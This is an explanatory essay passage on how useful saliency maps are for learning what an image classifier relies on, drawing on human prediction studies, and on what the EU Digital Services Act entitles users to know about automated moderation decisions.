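### Learning what the model relies on

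A surgeon quoted in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* thought a saliency map helped with understanding how the AI worked, but added, "I don't see how this particular visualisation is helpful" for training or decisions. Surgeons in that study rated the map the least effective explanation overall. One complaint was that it concentrated on obvious anatomical boundaries and less on the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous. An auditor might want to know this about the model, even if it doesn't help a surgeon operate.

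One way to test whether someone has learned what a model relies on is to ask them to predict its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most groups also saw a map for each image. All participants then predicted the model's answers on seven new images without maps. Removing the maps for the test matters because a map could give away the answer without teaching anything about the model.

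The researchers measured usefulness as

usefulness = accuracy of people who had studied maps / accuracy of people who had not

The first task used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The model misclassified half of the images, so knowing about dogs and wolves didn't help people predict its answers. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps, a usefulness of 1.34. People who had studied control maps that did not depend on the model predicted 61.4% correctly.

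Maps also helped, though less, when the model had to tell apart two families of leaves. People who had studied SmoothGrad maps scored 86.3%, compared with 78.6% for people who had seen no maps. In the third task, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods significantly improved people's predictions.

Colin and colleagues think the foxes were harder because a map shows where the model looks but not what it finds there. The snow is outside the animal, so a map of the husky model immediately reveals the mistake. If a model distinguishes two foxes by the shape of their ears, the map highlights both pairs of ears without showing how they differ. Maps were also less useful when the regions they highlighted in the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But there were only three tasks, and the foxes may have been harder for other reasons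 too.

For the mugs, this suggests that an auditor could use faithful maps to learn that model B relies on stickers, but would struggle to learn from them how long a scratch has to be before model A rejects the mug.

Maps that did well on deletion tests were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. Auditors still need faithful maps, because someone who studies a false map of model B will wrongly expect it to accept unscratched mugs with stickers. But a faithful map also has to be readable, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores may produce maps that people can't interpret.

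An operator deals with one rejected part, but an auditor should also see images of accepted items and pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the same mug with and without its sticker. Rerunning the judge on those pairs would test any rule the maps suggested.

### What an appellant is entitled to know

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host other people's content to send users a statement of reasons for some decisions, and it lists what the statement must include. The rule applies when a company removes or demotes something a user has posted, restricts payments, or suspends the service or the user's account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. This would cover a marketplace that removes a seller's photograph of a mug because it believes the picture is an AI fake, which its terms forbid. It probably wouldn't cover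 the refusal of a refund, because that restricts no content, and it doesn't cover a factory's rejection of a part.

The table lists the required contents and what a marked location could contribute.

| The statement must include | What a location could supply |
|---|---|
| The measure taken and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long | Nothing |
| The facts and circumstances the company relied on | One of the facts, if the decision depended on it |
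| Any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision | Nothing |
| The law or the term of the contract on which the decision rests | Nothing |
| Why the content is illegal or breaks that term | The place, but not what is wrong there |
| How to challenge the decision | Nothing |

Article 17 requires the statement to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can challenge the decision effectively. It doesn't require a heat map or an account of how a model works, but a location can help the user make that challenge. If the platform says that the handle's outline merges with the background in a way no real mug's would, the seller can photograph the handle from another angle.

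The company must state the facts it relied on, so faithfulness matters to an appellant. If the platform removes the photograph automatically because the detector responded to the background, a statement with a box around the handle gives the wrong fact. If a moderator examines the handle and decides on that basis, the same box is accurate, whatever the detector used.

Sometimes the most useful fact about a judgment has no location in the image. For example, the marketplace detector's verdict sometimes depended on how a file had been saved. Learning this would help a seller whose genuine photograph is misclassified more than seeing a map would, because she could then send the original file from her camera.

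If she complains, Article 20 of the same law requires all but small platforms to have qualified staff supervise the decision rather than leave it entirely to automated means. The person who reviews her complaint is then an operator, as open to persuasion by a misplaced box as the radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' study were. Some radiology systems guard against this by revealing their marks only after the doctor has searched the image. A platform could likewise have its reviewer examine the photograph and write down any faults before seeing the detector's verdict or mark.
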